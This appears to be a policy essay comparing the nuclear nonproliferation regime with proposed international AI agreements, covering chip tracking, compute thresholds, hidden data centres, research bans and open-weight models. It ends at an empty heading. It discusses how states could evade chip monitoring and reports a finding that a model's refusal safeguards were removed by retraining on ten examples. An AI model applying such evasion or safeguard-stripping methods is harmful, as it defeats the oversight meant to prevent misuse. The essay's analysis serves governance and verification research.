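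Fuhrmann's and Miller's results conflict less than they seem to, because the two measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Some governments may also have sought nuclear help because they already wanted a bomb, in which case the help did not cause them to want one. The evidence that civilian nuclear technology helps spread weapons is strongest for enrichment and reprocessing, and weak for ordinary power reactors under safeguards.

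### How much the NPT did, and the new talk of a bomb

The NPT probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say by how much. The sixfold difference that Fuhrmann and Lupu found is too uncertain to treat as the size of the effect. The cases suggest that the treaty worked mainly on countries that were undecided or willing to give up the bomb if their neighbours did too. Stopping a government that was determined to get the bomb usually took pressure from a country it depended on. Even so, that pressure was easier to apply because most countries had already accepted the treaty's rule.

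If this is right, changes in American policy could weaken the regime more than one would expect from its membership figures. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that the next countries to seek the bomb will be American allies who no longer trust American protection. A survey of foreign policy elites in sixteen European NATO countries provides limited evidence for this. American threats to abandon allies that spent too little on defence modestly raised support for getting nuclear weapons, and an unconditional reduction in the American commitment raised it more.

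South Korea and Poland fit this pattern. Recent polls have found that around 70% of South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb, and in January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility publicly. That April the United States gave South Korea a larger role in discussions of nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that the country should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Governments can use such talk to get more protection from an ally, so it is poor evidence that they have decided to build a bomb. If South Korea did build one, it would risk losing the imported fuel for the reactors that supply about 30% of its electricity.

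For Saudi Arabia, the main benefit of the NPT is Iran's promise not to have a nuclear bomb, which it would lose if Iran left the treaty and built one. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, so a supplier could not put pressure on it by withholding fuel, but it does depend on American weapons.

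Outside powers might then try to restrain Saudi Arabia, as the United States did with Taiwan, but they may find it harder to work together. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation that supported the regime.

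## Could AI be inspected in the same way?

Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but governments will refuse to admit them if inspections would reveal too much else. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) builds a theory of arms control on this tension, using two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a plant that enriches uranium for reactors looks much like one that enriches it for bombs. The more alike the two uses look, the more inspection a treaty needs.

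Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It affects how much inspectors would learn beyond what they came to check. In a drone factory they could learn secrets about many other military and commercial drones, while at an enrichment plant they learn almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Best prospects for agreement. Two episodes, including long-range rockets from 1970 | Agreement possible if inspection stays limited. 16 episodes, including warships |
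| Military use hard to recognise | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection. Six episodes, including nuclear technology | A "dead zone" for agreement. Five episodes, including space technology from 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed category as they developed, which makes 29 episodes in all.

### Rockets, anti-satellite weapons and nuclear plants

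In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American negotiators asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from a few well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits that each could check with its own satellites.

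Space weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful technology. In the 1960s, American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. But from the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and shipping companies had come to depend on satellites. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal sensitive information and so create "an unacceptable risk".

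Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry. They did not mention any danger to military secrets outside that industry, and they saw a benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

These cases fit the theory, though other causes also contributed. The Reagan administration was developing its own anti-satellite missile and may not have wanted a ban. Vaynman and Volpe scored each technology only as high or low, which leaves room for judgement. They also count the BWC, an agreement in the dead zone, as support for the theory because it has no inspectors. The theory is therefore more convincing about what kind of inspection states will accept than about whether they will reach an agreement.

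### What the theory implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and they expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems will look alike from outside, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings. But because AI will be part of so many weapons and products, that access could expose secrets far beyond the system being inspected. They suggest that governments try to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, states could agree not to attack one another's hospitals with AI-run hacking tools, and nobody would have to inspect a model. However, other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

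This is a forecast, since AI is not one of the 24 technologies in the dataset. The dataset covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors or technologies that only support or improve weapons. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of the excluded items would score as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. They add that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence about whether inspection could work.

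Their nuclear case also suggests a way around part of the problem. They scored the capacity to make fissile material, which is an input to the bomb. An AI agreement could likewise limit computation, an input to AI, whatever it is used for. Inspectors would then not have to tell military from civilian use, just as the IAEA does not have to show what a state intended to do with missing plutonium. But integration would still be a problem, because one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army.

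### Why proposals focus on chips

Developers train a modern AI model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a computer file, so critics object that inspectors cannot control AI as they control uranium. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that this is true of the finished model but not of the training, which takes very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy. If past trends continue, the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce, and use computing capacity equal to tens of millions of Nvidia H100 chips.

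Few companies can make such chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that this concentration makes it feasible to monitor production.

Chips resemble fissile material in being hard to make and necessary for the dangerous product, but they differ in ways that matter to an inspector:

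| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Enrichment or reprocessing plants, which a number of countries have | A supply chain with only a few companies at key steps |
| Signs of its presence | Radiation | Heat and power use, which stand out only at large sites |
| Accounting | Plants that handle liquids or powders must measure it, with some error | Inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers |
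| Time to switch to forbidden use | Days to months | Possibly minutes, by loading different software |
| After use | A bomb consumes it | The same chips can start another training run |
| Ageing | Plutonium and uranium stay usable for many years | Newer chips soon outperform old ones |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Amount needed | Set mostly by physics and weapon design | Falls as training methods improve |

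Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because a data centre has nothing like the large measurement errors of a plutonium plant. But chips can be switched to a forbidden use much faster, which is a serious disadvantage for inspectors. The IAEA can leave a plutonium store alone for weeks because a thief would still need time to make bomb parts. Chips that run a permitted model in the morning could be training a forbidden one by the afternoon, so inspectors would have to monitor them almost continuously.

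The last two rows of the table have no real nuclear counterpart. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the release of trained weights could undermine controls on hardware. Someone who obtains a leaked bomb design still needs plutonium, but someone who obtains leaked weights already has the finished model and can run it with far fewer chips than it took to train. Chip inspections could therefore help prevent the training of a dangerous model, but would do much less once its weights were public.

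The computation needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut it by about two-thirds each year. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants a long halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans, and their paper includes a full draft treaty.

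### Keeping monitored chips within the rules

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing a chip agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention went to chips already under monitoring. Recent technical work has the same focus. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes collecting evidence at a data centre's link to the outside world to show how the site uses its chips. It does not cover undeclared chips.

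Inspectors at a declared site could watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to check the results. A more ambitious method is proof of training. The chips save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record a short digital fingerprint of each copy. The developer later gives a log of the training to inspectors, who repeat a few randomly chosen stretches. If the weights they get don't match the fingerprints, the log is false. Inspectors could in principle check a long training run this way with a small fraction of the computation it required, but nobody has yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient.

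Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 such mechanisms on a four-point scale:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
| Near term | A registry of chips, software that checks where a chip is, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, proof of training, built-in off-switches |
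| Speculative | Locks that let a training run start only when several governments approve it |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least mature. Counters on the chip could take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to become widespread. Some methods rated as ready also have a weaker record than that rating suggests. Software has identified AI training from power use and other signals with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to disguise their work.

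Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about this task, because inspectors could have a data centre's power cut off if they could not rule out cheating. That would work technically, but a government is unlikely to sign a treaty that lets inspectors have its data centres shut down whenever they are unsure. Ansari suggests a more modest standard, modelled on the IAEA's seals. A determined state could probably break into its own chips, but it should not be able to do so without leaving evidence.

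Disclosure is the harder problem for a treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve the run. The draft forbids them to take data away, but they could remember what they had read. Chemical companies can cover equipment that an inspector doesn't need to see, but AI inspectors would need to see the code to check it. Automated checks that report only whether a run is within the rules would reveal less, but both governments would have to trust the software.

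### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. A registry could record each chip from production to installation, and the treaty could forbid transfers to unmonitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today, and note that governments could halt production if tracking failed. Tracking would become harder if more countries learned to make advanced chips. China is investing heavily in making them, and Ansari found that experts disagree about how far behind it is.

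American export controls already provide a partial test. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but others pass through server makers, distributors and many small resellers. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked Congress to give it $450 million for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not be enough.

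They rate ten ways of checking exports that could be in place within about a year. Tracing a chip through its shipping papers scores low for effectiveness, because people can forge documents. On-site inspection scores high but is slow and costly. Sending a chip a coded question and timing the reply also scores high, and is cheaper. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds. A reply within that time proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away, since the signal has to go there and back. A slow reply does not by itself prove that the chip is farther away, and chips still in a warehouse cannot answer. Nobody yet uses this method to enforce export controls, so its high rating is a prediction.

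Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers already shipped there. Inspectors therefore need to check that the equipment works, as well as counting boxes and reading labels.

It is unclear how many chips are smuggled. Ansari quotes Belfield's view that most assessments found smuggling "relatively small and insignificant", but assessments can count only smuggling that somebody has noticed. Export controls can succeed by making chips scarce and expensive in China even if some get through, whereas a treaty would need to account for nearly all of them.

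### Finding hidden chips

A treaty would also have to deal with chips that governments had not declared. The main sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chiller found at a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

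Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. Their evidence is a single open analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the 10-megawatt figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

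Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres. A data centre drawing ten megawatts shows up in a power company's accounts, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw that much around the clock. A data centre drawing 100 kilowatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has searched public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images for the world's advanced AI chips. It located sites that hold 15% of an estimated 20.2 million chips. A full search could find more, because Epoch looked only for the largest sites. It could also identify the owners of 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

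### How long would a hidden site need?

Whether a hidden site matters depends on the compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a rule applies. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, defend such thresholds as an indirect but practical measure of risk. Regulators can calculate the computation before training starts, while tests of the finished model may miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

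The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations and require monitoring of training that uses more than 10^22. Any cluster with more than the computing power of 16 H100 chips would have to be at a declared site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so this rule would affect few private individuals.

The time a cluster needs for a training run is:

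time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision the draft uses, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they run at 40% of capacity, sixteen of them perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second and would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Ten thousand would take about three days.

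| H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 5,000 years | No |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10 months | 800 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 80 years | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Yes, if nobody hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 10 months | Yes, and it is hard to hide |

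Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and 50% use, which cuts the time for 16 chips to two years. On either estimate, their 16-chip line makes forbidden training on undeclared chips slow. But satellites become reliable only at sites about 600 times that size. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in a month, and satellites might well miss it. The draft would therefore depend on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies to find such sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the line would probably be difficult.

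A higher threshold would be easier to enforce. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would set the ban at 10^27 operations, which 10,000 hidden chips would need eight years to reach. But that threshold would also permit training runs a thousand times larger than the draft treaty would. Existing law is milder than any of these proposals. The EU places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations but does not ban the training. President Trump revoked a 2023 American reporting rule in January 2025.

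Any fixed threshold also weakens with time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, after three years a developer could match a 10^24 model with one twenty-seventh of the computation. Sixteen chips could do that in about ten weeks instead of five years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts lower the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one's test results with less computation. That would keep the rule up to date, but it would also put the threshold further below what inspectors can detect.

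Ansari lists other weaknesses. A training threshold does not count the computation a finished model uses to work through a problem, although more of that computation can make the model more capable. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. Training also no longer has to happen at a single site. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the largest ones.

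### Checking a ban on research

Because better methods would weaken any limit on computation, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Checking such a ban is harder than counting chips. A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), cites a study of the improved methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of those methods. Eight is half the number the draft treaty lets anyone own without declaring them, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small.

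Some things would help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger and more visible clusters to find out which are useful. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people are able to advance the field. Scher also expects that criminalising the research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative.

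Scher lists 28 measures that could help, five of which encourage compliance or limit the spread of knowledge instead of checking anything. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look most useful against secret projects. At declared companies, software could scan code for forbidden experiments and alert a human only when it found something. Inspectors could also check large training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. This would make it hard for a secret group that discovered a better method to use it on the world's largest clusters.

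Hidden data centres are the hardest problem here too, and automation is making it worse. A secret project currently needs skilled people, any of whom might talk. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, a secret project will need mainly chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher is unsure how well governments could verify a research ban. A ban meant to slow progress looks easier to justify, since it could work even if some small projects escaped notice. The case looks much weaker if a single undetected project would be a catastrophe, which is the draft treaty's premise.

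## Who would be bound by an AI agreement, and what of those outside it?

Governments would have to agree on whom the limits bind before inspectors could count any chips. The NPT divides its members by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, while the CWC applies the same rules to all of its members. Two proposals for AI borrow from these treaties, and a third relies mainly on threats instead of a treaty.

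### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports depend on safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. To qualify, a country would have to regulate its largest training runs and keep track of its chips. A country that failed could qualify later, so the agreement would not create permanent classes of states, as the NPT does.

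A few governments could start an AI agreement, because the companies that dominate chipmaking are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield would begin with a registry based on reports from as few as six firms, then add audits and security features on the chips, and only at the end withhold chips from countries that stayed out. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country could not escape the rule for long by stockpiling them.

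The leading countries would have to accept inspection and assess the risks of large training runs in advance, but they could keep building more capable models. Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and their companies train the most advanced models together. He concedes that critics could call the agreement unfair for the same reason they call the NPT unfair, and that big chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it.

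Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at American export controls and American fears of spying. He argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to get the chips that the export controls deny it. But China would have to open its data centres to a body its rivals had designed, and it would probably prefer to make its own chips.

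### One ban, with two governments in charge

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids all parties from training models above its compute threshold. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. As in the CWC, all parties have the same duties, but their power is unequal. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, appoints the head of the technical body and can veto its decisions. The council can also amend the treaty for all parties if its members agree.

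Like the NPT with its 1967 date, the draft has a cut-off date that would let those who moved early keep what they had, although it does not divide states into classes. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. The owners could keep running these models and modify them using up to 10^23 operations, but a country without such a model could not train one.

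The council's power also weakens inspection. A party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but both council members would have to approve it, so the United States and China could each block a search of their own territory. The CWC gives an accused state no such veto. Scher and colleagues rely instead on American and Chinese inspectors stationed at declared sites and on each country's intelligence agencies. That might reassure the United States and China, but it would reassure the other members less, because they would have to trust the two to report each other.

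In return, members could buy chips, use existing models and get exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But they would need the council's consent to import chipmaking machines, and the council would consider how likely the buyer was to leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

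Under a third approach, the great powers are free to develop AI but threaten any rival that tries to get superintelligence alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Delaney's summary of the argument, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival gets superintelligence first, so they will stop that rival with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres and power supplies.

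Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a nonproliferation policy for everyone else. Governments would keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile regimes, much as they guard fissile material. The great powers could later develop more advanced AI under joint supervision and negotiate how to share the benefits.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Strategy of Hendrycks and colleagues |
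|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build the most advanced AI | Developers in countries that meet the safeguards | Nobody, until the limits are lifted | The great powers, if none seeks superintelligence alone |
| What other states get | Advanced chips, if they qualify | Monitored chips, existing models and protection from a race | Possibly a negotiated share of the benefits later |
| What the leaders give up | Freedom from outside inspection | Larger training runs, and the American lead | The chance to dominate |
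| What outsiders face | No advanced chips | No chips or chipmaking machines, and force as a last resort | Denial of chips and weights, or sabotage |

One practical advantage of deterrence is that no government has to sign an agreement. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would probably only delay progress, and also warns of military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers, a rival's only remaining threat would be a missile attack.

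Both sides would also have to recognise when to sabotage. A training run that might lead to superintelligence can look like any other large run, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. A government could attack too early out of fear, or too late because it did not know what a rival's model could do. The threat of sabotage might also push developers to hide their data centres, as Iraq hid its enrichment work after Israel bombed its reactor.

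The draft treaty keeps the same threat but adds rules. Parties could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware to stop superintelligence, normally after trying sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and other parties would promise not to retaliate. The treaty's council would then review whether the attack was necessary. But it would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A country would also find it hard to keep its promise not to retaliate after another country had bombed its data centres.

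### What disarmament would mean for AI

Inspectors can watch a state dismantle a warhead, but if they watched it delete a model's weights, they could not be sure that no copy existed elsewhere. They could more easily check that chips had been destroyed, and the draft treaty requires a certificate for each batch destroyed. A duty to disarm would therefore make more sense as a limit on chips and future training than as a promise to give up existing models.

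Of the three proposals, only the draft treaty limits the leaders in this way. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the leaders could keep widening their lead while other countries accepted inspection in order to buy chips. That resembles the NPT without Article VI. Rivals would probably object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz's review of 43 works, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China do not yet share such a view of AI.

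Leaders could also offer more to those who accept limits. Under "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe modelled on Atoms for Peace, participating states would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and withhold key inputs from states that do not take part. Another plan, "NPT+", would let advanced AI spread to a limited number of countries under common rules on its use. Hatz notes that arrangements run by a club of advanced states risk creating the same hierarchy as the nuclear regime.

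The benefits of AI are easier to share than those of nuclear power in one respect, because a country can use a model over the internet without having the chips to train it or a copy of its weights. But whoever runs the model can cut that country off, as uranium suppliers did to India after its 1974 nuclear test. Many countries would depend on models run elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud regions, only 30 of which offer the chips used for AI. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters, and China has about 15%. A promise of access would therefore be worth more if it included some chips on the recipient's own territory.

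### When the limits would end

Under a permanent limit, people would lose the benefits of advanced AI even if researchers learned to make it safe. Scher and colleagues would keep their limit until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Their suggested criteria for lifting it include a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project.

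Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the BWC and the Paris climate agreement. None of them names an achievement that would end the treaty because its purpose had been met. Most of their exit rules deal with a state that wants to leave early. Finke therefore rated possible conditions for raising a compute limit:

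| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state's claim of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
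| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but they show the main difficulty, which is that the condition that tracks danger best is harder to verify than a calendar date. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If passing the first trial had been the condition for raising the limit, the parties would have raised it too soon.

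Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to work out the conditions in that time. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties failed to agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The limits in Finke's plan would expire unless governments that wanted to keep them won an extension, so a government that wanted to race could wait. The draft treaty's ban is indefinite, and either the United States or China could keep it in force by refusing to change it. But an expiry date would give weaker members bargaining power, because they could refuse to renew unless the leaders had shared the benefits they promised. Non-nuclear states lost that power when they made the NPT permanent in 1995.

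### Four months' notice, or twelve

Finke would also let a member leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. One such event would be a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtaining enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data centre. Members would want to be free to train larger models before it caught up. The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. A member that gave notice when building began would be free of the limit at about the time the data centre was ready. With 12 months' notice, it could remain bound for another eight months.

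Four months is a fairly short notice period. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter one. Finke's calculation assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict the outsider's progress, but that they notice the construction as soon as it starts. If they found out two months late, they would still be bound for two months after the data centre opened. Four months would also be too long if construction were faster.

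A member might instead leave to race ahead. It would already have chips and data centres, so it could prepare during the notice period and finish a training run above the old limit within days of leaving. The other members would have four months to change its mind, only one month more than the NPT allows.

Scher and colleagues give the remaining members more protection. Their draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and a state that left could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. A departing state must also hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. This rule would close the gap that let North Korea leave the NPT with plutonium plants it had built as a member. But a great power that wanted to leave to use its chips would hardly surrender them first. The rule would work better on a country that depended on imports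 and had only a few large sites.

The two notice periods rest on different assumptions about outsiders. Twelve months is dangerous for the members unless they can stop everyone else from getting chips. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Even without the clause, international law might allow a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that it had not foreseen.

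### States and companies that stay out

The NPT has survived for more than fifty years with a few nuclear-armed states outside it, but a treaty meant to prevent even one superintelligence from being built would not work with even one capable country outside it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

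China would be the hardest state to pressure from outside because it has a growing chip industry. Countries that import nearly all their advanced chips would lose far more by staying out. Taiwan poses a different problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI.

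Companies cannot join or refuse a treaty, so their governments would have to regulate them, and a company that disliked the rules could try to move to a country outside the treaty. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. The company would still need chips there, so the threat depends on whether suppliers withhold chips from the host country. Countries that had restricted their own companies would have commercial as well as safety reasons to enforce a ban on supplying chips. They would also face pressure to make exceptions for useful partners, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India in 2008.

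Outsiders can also rent computing power abroad. The draft treaty would let them use chips in member states as long as inspectors monitored the work, though members could later end this access. Renting keeps outsiders' work where inspectors can see it. A complete cut-off would make large training runs harder for them, but would also give them more reason to buy smuggled chips or build their own.

Denying chips to outsiders works best as a way to gain time. An outsider that could buy no more chips would fall behind, but better training methods would let it do more each year with the chips it had. The draft treaty's research ban is meant to slow that improvement, but would not bind researchers in countries that had not joined.

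### Models that anyone can download

A company outside a treaty might also publish the weights of its model, and cutting off the company's chips afterwards would not undo the release. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI later published gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Both amounts exceed the draft treaty's limit.

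Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already published. They would instead ban modifying such models with more than 10^23 operations, which on their assumptions would take 16 H100 chips about ten weeks. The ban could prevent someone from making an old model much more capable. But it would not protect the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because weakening those can take far less computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

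Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless argues that restricting access to open models may make the world less safe. Many countries cannot train their own models, so a published one is among the few ways they can use AI without depending on a foreign company. If governments remove that option without replacing it, Gomes expects users to turn to smuggled chips, informal copies and providers that regulators cannot reach. DeepSeek built R1 despite American chip controls, and American prosecutors have described a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in about eight months. The experiment with ten examples also worked on a closed model whose owner let customers retrain it, so keeping weights secret does not remove the weakness.

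Hendrycks and colleagues reply that publication is irreversible. If a company discovers that its closed model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can add safeguards, block the user or withdraw the model. It can also check the examples that customers use to retrain it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this. Hendrycks and colleagues would therefore rule out publishing the weights of models with especially dangerous abilities.

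Gomes's evidence shows that some chips get past the restrictions, but not that the restrictions increase the danger. $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, a small number compared with the millions in use. That matters little if the aim is to slow a rival's industry, but it matters a great deal under the draft treaty, because 5,000 chips could complete a forbidden training run in about a week.

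Separating models by what they can do resolves part of the disagreement. The case for openness is strongest for models that help a hospital or a school and add little to what a criminal can already do, while the case for restriction is strongest for those that give many people expert help with a weapon. Gomes proposes instead to publish weights widely but put security features on the chips that run them. This would help in data centres with new chips, but would do less about smaller models, which people can already run on ordinary computers and which Gomes acknowledges are spreading.

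### Where governments stand in December 2026

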